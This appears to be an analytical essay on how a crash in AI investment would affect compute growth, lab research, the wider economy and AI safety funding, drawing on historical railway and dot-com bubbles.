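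The evidence from 2026 suggests that Whitfill and colleagues were wrong to leave out research labour, but it doesn't show that labour can replace chips completely. A crash would probably slow progress by less than their equation implies, and the difference should grow as AI gets better at research.

The timing could matter even more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better ones largely by themselves, less than a year away. If that were right, a crash might come too late to make much difference. He also notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so earlier forecasts of this kind erred on the slow side. But this extrapolation assumes that each improvement in research makes the next come sooner, and Naam's comparison gives good reason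 to doubt that real research will follow the benchmarks so closely.

### Why might a crash do little harm?

Companies order compute long before they use it. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, argues that past investment has "baked in" a lot of growth. He thinks that if companies cut capital spending now, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and by then further advances might have brought investors back.

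Epoch AI's lead-time estimates from 2025 support him. Lead time here means the time between planning a project and putting it to use, and it increases with the size of the investment.

| What a lab needs | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
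| A very large data centre or power station | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A data centre started in early 2026 might open in 2027 or 2028 even if investors lost confidence in between, but only if the project had enough money to finish. Because chip factories also take years to build, cancelling one in 2027 would leave a gap in supply in 2031 or 2032, perhaps long after demand had recovered.

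Part of the slowdown that people might blame on a crash would have happened anyway, because lead times would lengthen even if the boom continued. Epoch AI thinks each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to them, since bigger projects need new data centres, then power stations and eventually chip factories. Investors who want to see the returns from one stage before paying for the next therefore have to wait longer each time. On the old trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until about 2035.

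Some companies could also keep investing through a crash. The hyperscalers have large businesses outside AI. Shane Greenstein told Transformer that big technology companies held so much cash before the boom that economists wondered why they didn't invest it or return it to shareholders. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls enough votes to keep spending even if other shareholders object. Transformer suggests a rich company that still believed in AI could buy compute for a small fraction of its cost and perhaps speed up its own research.

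AI labs also have more revenue to spend now. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. A lab that earns enough to pay for its own chips can keep expanding when investors leave, though it could also lose some customers in a crash.

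A crash might even reduce wasted compute. Leading labs keep their methods secret, so they probably use a lot of compute discovering the same things. If one lab failed and another took over its chips and researchers, the combined lab could stop repeating some of that work and train a larger model. It would also face less competition, which might make it less willing to take risks.

### Why might it do a lot of harm?

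AI progress depends unusually heavily on growing investment. A reader who discussed the question with Todd compared AI with the iPhone. In 2017 Apple held more than $250 billion in cash and apparently had no good way to invest it, so losing some funding would hardly have affected its phones. AI labs, by contrast, have relied on rapid growth in both money and researchers. After hearing Todd's point about lead times, the reader still expected a slowdown, but thought falling investment and slower progress were less likely to keep reinforcing each other.

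Todd has become less sure that share prices could crash without investment falling much. He found this more plausible when hyperscalers' capital spending was lower relative to their revenue and less of the money was borrowed. Lenders can refuse to renew loans even when a company's managers want to keep building. In late 2025, Transformer reported that Oracle would need to borrow another $100 billion over four years for its deal with OpenAI, which would almost double Oracle's debt.

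The cuts might fall mainly on research, because serving customers brings in money immediately. A lab might, for example, spend 60 per cent of its compute budget on R&D and 40 per cent on customers. If investors withdrew enough funding to cut that budget by 30 per cent, and the lab protected its service to customers, its spending on R&D compute would have to halve. Compute rents would then need to halve to keep its research at the same level.

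Chip and memory makers would probably cut back too. In October 2022, during a memory slump, the South Korean company SK Hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. It later became the leading supplier of the fast memory that AI chips use. Nvidia and its suppliers could also spend less on developing new chips, just as optical equipment makers cut their development spending after the telecom crash.

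Small reductions in this kind of research add up. If the computing power a dollar buys normally grew by 40 per cent a year but grew by only 20 per cent a year after a crash, a dollar would buy less than half as much after five years as it would have without the crash. Cheap second-hand chips couldn't offset this for long, because the best of them would be at least five years old by then.

Transformer concludes that a crash would probably push back forecasts of artificial general intelligence if it drove away ordinary investors, because hardly any of them allow for a fall in investment. That seems right for the field as a whole, even if one or two rich companies benefited from the crash.

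### How would different crashes compare?

The table below gives rough numbers for three kinds of crash, each starting at the end of 2026. It assumes that leading labs' R&D compute grew fourfold a year over the previous four years, and that with steady investment it would have doubled each year instead, making it a sixteenth as large by the end of 2026. These growth rates are only illustrative.

| Path | Yearly growth, 2027–30 | R&D compute at end of 2030 (boom at end of 2026 = 1) | Time behind a continued boom |
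|---|---|---|---|
| Boom continues | 4× | 256 | – |
| Shares fall, spending holds | 2.5× | 39 | 1.4 years |
| Two-year funding stop | 1.3× for two years, then 2.5× | 11 | 2.3 years |
| Long slump | 1.3× | 2.9 | 3.2 years |
| Steady investment | 2× | 1 | 4 years |

The first kind of crash is closest to what had happened by early December 2026, when AI shares had fallen but construction was still growing. If companies kept raising their spending as planned, labs would lose nothing compared with a continued boom, but would get no cheap chips. The table uses a slightly worse case, in which spending stays at its 2026 level instead of growing by 80 per cent a year.

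On that assumption, companies would still add chips every year. If computing power per dollar improved by 40 per cent a year and no chips wore out, the world's total AI compute would grow sevenfold in four years, compared with 40-fold if spending kept rising. Leading labs' compute could grow about 2.5-fold a year only if they kept taking a larger share of the total. If their share stayed the same, it would grow about 1.6-fold a year. Even then, they would have far more compute in 2030 than with steady investment.

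A two-year funding stop would make compute cheaper, but the lost growth would outweigh the savings. A lab that could afford to double its compute when prices halved would gain the equivalent of half a year's growth at the boom's pace, compared with the loss of 2.3 years shown in the table. In practice, orders already under way would delay part of the slowdown until 2028, and long lead times would delay part of the recovery. At the end of 2030, labs would have so much less compute than in a continued boom that, by Tadepalli's equation, they would need about 14 times as much research labour to improve their software at the same speed.

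This comparison probably overstates the delay from a crash, because a boom could hardly sustain fourfold annual growth until 2030. Leading labs would have to increase their share of the world's AI compute more than sixfold, on the same assumptions. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more closely on total chip production once they use a much larger share, and annual capital spending is already close to $1 trillion. If growth would have slowed to 2.5-fold a year even without a crash, the two-year stop would leave labs 1.4 years behind instead of 2.3. They would still have about 11 times as much compute as under steady investment.

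A long slump would be much harder to make up for. Labs would need about 40 times as much research labour as in the continued boom to make software progress at the same speed, and they would have far fewer chips to run AI researchers on. Even so, they would have nearly three times as much compute at the end of 2030 as with steady investment, because of the large lead they gained during the boom.

If the slump continued, steady investment would catch up in the middle of 2033, or by the spring of 2028 if "steady" meant tripling each year instead of doubling. Both dates assume that labs in the slump can afford to replace old chips and still increase their total by 30 per cent a year. Chips bought in 2026 would reach the end of a six-year life in 2032, so if labs couldn't replace them, steady investment could catch up sooner.

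## Is later progress a good reason to accept an overbuild?

Even after a long slump, AI labs might have more compute in 2030 than steady investment would have given them. People who defend bubbles think this kind of gain is worth the waste. Stratechery, following Perez, describes earlier technology bubbles as "not regrettable, but necessary".

The economic case starts from how little of an invention's value its owner keeps. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating American companies kept 3.7 per cent of the value of new ideas between 1948 and 2001, while the rest went to others, mostly consumers. At that rate, the owner of a $100 project that creates $1,000 in benefits would keep $37 and lose $63, but society as a whole would gain $900. This gap between the owner's return and society's is much wider than the one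 Morck describes for corporate research.

Nordhaus's figure is an average for innovation in general, so it is weak evidence about surplus capacity. An idle data centre creates no benefits to share. Even large benefits justify the waste only if the losses fall on people who chose to take the risk, there was no cheaper way to make the same progress, and faster progress is good.

### Who paid for earlier crashes?

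The railway mania of the 1840s ruined many shareholders but harmed other people much less. William Quinn, who wrote a history of bubbles with John Turner, told Harford that a crash has limited effects when banks have stayed out of the boom. Parliament had also kept the railways' debts low. Still, Reuters' *There’s no such thing as a ‘good’ bubble* (2025) says the mania contributed to the British banking crisis of 1847. Railway companies were collecting instalments from shareholders that year, which took money out of the banks, though a poor harvest and expensive grain imports did too.

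The American railway crash of 1873 spread much further. Ahamed (2026) explains in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* that bonds had paid for more than three-quarters of the construction. Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100 million for a line to the Pacific coast but had raised only $14 million by the start of 1873. He began lending the railway his depositors' money, which they could withdraw at any time. In September the largest New York banks refused to lend him any more, his bank closed, and the stock exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years, a third of American railway bonds had stopped paying interest.

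Ahamed thinks the crash set the railway network back by half a decade. Reuters describes high unemployment and social unrest for the rest of the 1870s, so much of the harm fell on people who had never owned a railway bond. Besides the overbuild, a war between France and Prussia helped cause the crash by making European investors less willing to lend.

In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq lost almost 80 per cent of its value, but the recession was mild. The Federal Reserve cut short-term interest rates to 1 per cent, and the government's budget went from surplus to deficit, a boost worth 5.5 per cent of GDP. Reuters argues that the low rates then fed the housing boom that ended in the 2008 crisis, which would make the dot-com crash far more costly than it looked.

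That probably overstates the role of interest rates. *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2016) cites a calculation that rates high enough to prevent the housing boom would have caused a deeper slowdown than the crisis did. If stopping the boom would have required such high rates, low rates can explain only part of it.

### Does debt make a crash worse?

Jordà and colleagues compared recessions in 17 advanced economies since 1870. They left out data from 2007 onwards so that the global financial crisis couldn't influence the results. They defined a bubble as an unusually large rise in share or house prices followed by a fall of at least 15 per cent.

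| Type of recession | GDP per person after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| No bubble | 1% lower | 7% higher |
| Share-price bubble | 2% lower | 4% higher |
| Housing bubble after fast credit growth | Deeper fall than with no bubble | Still below its starting level |

In recessions with a share-price bubble, the speed of earlier credit growth made no significant difference to the recovery, but in those with a housing bubble, the recovery was much worse when credit had grown fast. Most people buy houses with borrowed money and shares with their savings. When house prices fall, some borrowers sell their homes or spend less to reduce their debts, which pushes prices and incomes down further.

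The study measures total lending in each economy, so it can't separate an industry that borrowed heavily from one that didn't. Its results therefore don't show that a bubble in AI shares would be harmless, or that AI debt would lead to a crisis like the one in 2008. The American railways of 1873 are a closer match for AI, because the companies building them had borrowed much of the money.

Debt affects who bears a loss and how far it spreads. The Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is worth about $30 billion, and its owners have borrowed $27 billion against it. If its value fell by 40 per cent, to $18 billion, the owners would lose their $3 billion and the lenders would be $9 billion short, not counting any payment from Meta. If the owners had borrowed only a quarter of its value, roughly what Parliament allowed British railways, they would bear the whole $12 billion loss. The lenders would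 lose nothing and would have no reason to stop lending to other businesses.

How quickly lenders could need their own money back also matters. Ahamed sees a similarity between Cooke's bank and today's private credit funds, some of which lend to data centres. If a fund lets its investors withdraw early while its loans run for years, it may have to sell those loans cheaply when many investors want to leave at once. Woods (2026), in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Who Gets the Bill?*, adds that chip makers, developers and lenders can each have good reasons to take part even though the assumptions they rely on can't all come true.

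In the study, GDP per person five years after a typical share-price bust was three percentage points lower than after an ordinary recession. For the US economy in 2026, that would be about $1 trillion a year. If the gap widened steadily from one point to three, the lost output would total $3.4 trillion over five years. Furman's milder simulation implies about $1.2 trillion if the economy never made up the lost growth. These figures only indicate the scale, because Jordà and colleagues don't claim that bubbles cause the extra damage, and a bad recession can also bring share prices down.

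### What would people pay if they never chose to invest in AI?

Many people own AI shares without choosing them. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, 62 per cent of Americans said in 2025 that they owned shares. Twenty companies made up 52 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and AI businesses dominated the top ten. Someone who saves for retirement through an index fund has therefore invested heavily in AI.

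Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, has warned that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust could cost American households more than $20 trillion. Much of the lost wealth would be recent gains, and richer households own most of the shares. But if households cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for every dollar they lost, spending would fall by $600 billion a year, and shops and restaurants with no connection to AI would lose customers.

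Gopinath thinks the government is less able to cushion a crash than it was in 2000, partly because it has far more debt. Odlyzko expects the Federal Reserve to step in anyway. He told the Bulletin that a bailout would increase the national debt and mostly help the wealthy, as profits and share prices recovered.

Electricity customers could also have to pay for equipment they don't need. Suppose a utility spends $1.2 billion on local lines and substations for a data centre and plans to recover the cost over 30 years, but the data centre closes after five. A million customers sharing the remaining $1 billion would each pay $40 a year for 25 years, before interest. If the data centre had signed a 15-year contract with an exit fee covering the remaining years, it would owe $400 million, and each customer would pay $24 a year instead.

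An exit fee is worth little if the company that owes it is bankrupt, so a deposit would protect customers better. By the end of 2025, nearly 30 states had proposed or approved special electricity rates for large users such as data centres. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School thinks new long-distance lines would still be useful after a crash, but much of the local equipment probably wouldn't.

Communities also worry about who would pay to demolish empty data centres if their developers went bankrupt, as Neuman (2026) reports in *Who will clean up when AI data centers become obsolete?* American coal companies must set aside money or post a bond to restore the land they mine. Towns could ask the same of data-centre developers before construction starts.

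Memory is different because a crash would relieve the shortage that AI demand has helped cause. If a phone contained $30 of memory before the shortage and memory prices then quadrupled, the phone would cost $90 more to make. Customers pay this extra cost whether or not AI investors make money. The shortage is therefore a reason to prefer steady investment to the boom, but also a reason not to let the boom continue.

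Ron Hetrick, a labour economist at the data firm Lightcast, thinks the AI boom has held back investment across the economy. "We have starved everything to feed one mouth," he told the Bulletin. According to the same article, Deutsche Bank warned in September 2025 that the United States might have been in recession without AI spending. If so, some of the workers and money that went into AI would otherwise have been idle, and other industries lost less than Hetrick suggests.

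### Was there a cheaper way?

Harford found Quinn, Turner and Odlyzko less positive about the railway manias than many people who cite the manias in defence of AI. Quinn says much of Europe planned its railways centrally, while the bubble left Britain with an inefficient network that still causes problems. Odlyzko thinks it is debatable whether society gained more from the mania of the 1860s than investors lost.

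Public construction worked well in Belgium. Odlyzko limits his doubts about public planning to Britain in the 1840s.

Regulated private building can also go wrong. Parliament had to approve every British railway, but Casson (2005) argues in *The evolution of the British railway network, 1825-1914* that rivalry between towns undermined Parliament's process for choosing between schemes. Established companies also used the process to block many worthwhile independent lines.

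Slower private building would have given people time to learn. Many British observers first heard in mid-1846 about Henri-Guillaume Desart, a Belgian engineer who used gravity models to forecast railway traffic. By then Parliament had authorised more than 3,500 miles of railway in two years. By the early 1850s, experts widely regarded direct lines between big cities as expensive mistakes. A delay of a few years might have prevented some of them, though many towns would have had to wait longer for a railway. Slower building looks even better for fibre, because the cable in place in 1997 could probably have carried the internet's traffic for years.

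For AI, governments could build public computing centres, but they would have to guess which chips and models researchers will need. They could instead leave those choices to companies, require deposits for grid equipment and site removal, and limit how much of a project its owners can fund with debt. This seems the most promising alternative because it leaves more of the losses with the people who chose the risk, though it would make construction slower and more expensive. If investors then refused to build, that would suggest they had been relying on other people to bear some of the losses.

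China is another possible comparison. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin that Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI in factories, logistics and public services than on building the most advanced models, which she thinks makes China less vulnerable to a crash. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones. This suggests that a country can get most of the benefit while spending less, but Chinese labs also learned from methods that American companies had paid to discover.

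### Is faster AI a good thing?

Suppose a boom brings AI's economic benefits forward by *T* years, and those benefits are worth a fraction *G* of GDP each year. If the crash costs a fraction *D* of one year's GDP in total, the boom is worth having only if

*G* × *T* > *D*

before counting any wasted construction. Lost output of $3.4 trillion is about 10 per cent of US GDP. If the boom brings AI forward by two years, the benefits must then be worth more than 5 per cent of GDP a year. With Furman's milder estimate, they need to be worth only about 1.75 per cent.

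The economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated that AI will raise GDP by between 1.1 and 1.6 per cent over ten years, which is too little to justify an overbuild in either case. But his estimate predates the AI agents of 2026 and now looks low. If AI raised GDP by 10 per cent, getting that gain two years earlier would be worth about $6.7 trillion, well above the cost of the worse recession. The case for accepting an overbuild therefore depends heavily on how much AI eventually raises GDP.

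Having new medicines earlier could matter more than extra income. If a new drug saves 50,000 lives a year, getting it to patients two years sooner saves 100,000 lives, though slow clinical trials could reduce the time gained.

David T, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a related argument. The forum is a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He was replying to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (Bouchard, 2025), which urges that community to rethink its belief that human-level AI is close. He warned that even a democratic decision to pause AI could do significant harm if the paused systems would never have become dangerous but would have helped medical research and economic growth.

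Other people on the forum fear that AI will become dangerous before anyone knows how to control it. They could see bringing AI forward by two years as the boom's greatest harm, and they might welcome a crash that slowed it down. Calculating investors' losses cannot settle the disagreement, because it is partly about what the next systems will be like.

### Would a crash help AI safety work?

Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, guessed that a 50 per cent fall in AI shares might delay transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, by a couple of years. But he also expected a crash to reduce the money available for AI safety, which includes technical research and policy meant to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes. Good Ventures, a large charitable foundation, still seemed to hold shares in Meta, and other donors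 had stakes in Anthropic. He thought a crash might halve donors' wealth.

Extra time helps only if people can use it. Suppose dangerous AI is four years away and a crash delays it to six. If safety researchers keep all their funding, they get six years of work done instead of four. If their funding halves for the whole period, they get only three years' worth done, so the crash leaves them worse prepared. The delay helps them only if their funding falls by less than a third.

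Donors could soften the cut by spending more of their savings. Time may also be worth more than this example implies, since governments can't negotiate a treaty twice as fast by hiring twice as many diplomats. But researchers may need to study more advanced models before they can solve some of the problems.

Some donors deliberately hold AI shares, a strategy called mission hedging. They expect to have more to give if AI advances quickly and safety work is urgent, and less if progress slows. A reader objected that this gives them a reason to oppose a pause in AI development. Todd shared the concern, but replied that donors who sell everything could give up more than 95 per cent of future returns if AI transforms the economy. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should make it easier for its shareholders to sell some of their shares before a crash.

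Todd also thought a crash would make people who warn about AI look like alarmists and make new rules harder to pass. Bouchard expects funding to survive but agrees that warnings about imminent human-level AI could lose credibility. Bouchard would see the crash as strong evidence that those warnings were misplaced, but AI shares could crash while AI keeps improving, if profits arrive too slowly for investors. Bouchard's post also said that generative AI could do little of practical value for businesses, which companies' spending in 2026 has shown to be wrong.

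Commenters replying to Bouchard disagreed about how bad losing safety funding would be. Mjreard argued that even a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI this decade justifies what the movement spends on it. Arepo replied that the money might do more good elsewhere, such as in nuclear disarmament, and that some plans made in the name of AI safety could increase the danger. Arepo considers it reasonable to put the risk of other catastrophes at 1 to 2 per cent a year, which adds up to between 10 and 18 per cent over a decade. If Arepo is right, a crash that moved donations from AI to other risks might do some good.

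Remmelt Ellen, in *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), sees a crash as the best opportunity to restrict AI companies. Ellen expects executives to be short of money and distracted, journalists to turn against them, and the public to be angry about the waste. Some campaigners would rather wait for a "warning shot", an accident that shows everyone the danger, but Ellen thinks that would be riskier because AI might by then be able to do enormous harm.

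When Ellen wrote this, OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year. Anthropic is now profitable and has plenty of cash, so a crash might weaken it much less. A reader also replied that the US government would probably support AI companies to stay ahead of China.

A crash might make people angry, as Ellen says, without leading to rules on dangerous AI. The crashes of 1929 and 2008 led mainly to new rules for banks and financial markets. After an AI crash, voters might care most about their savings and electricity bills, and politicians could respond with limits on borrowing and higher exit fees for data centres without making the models any safer.
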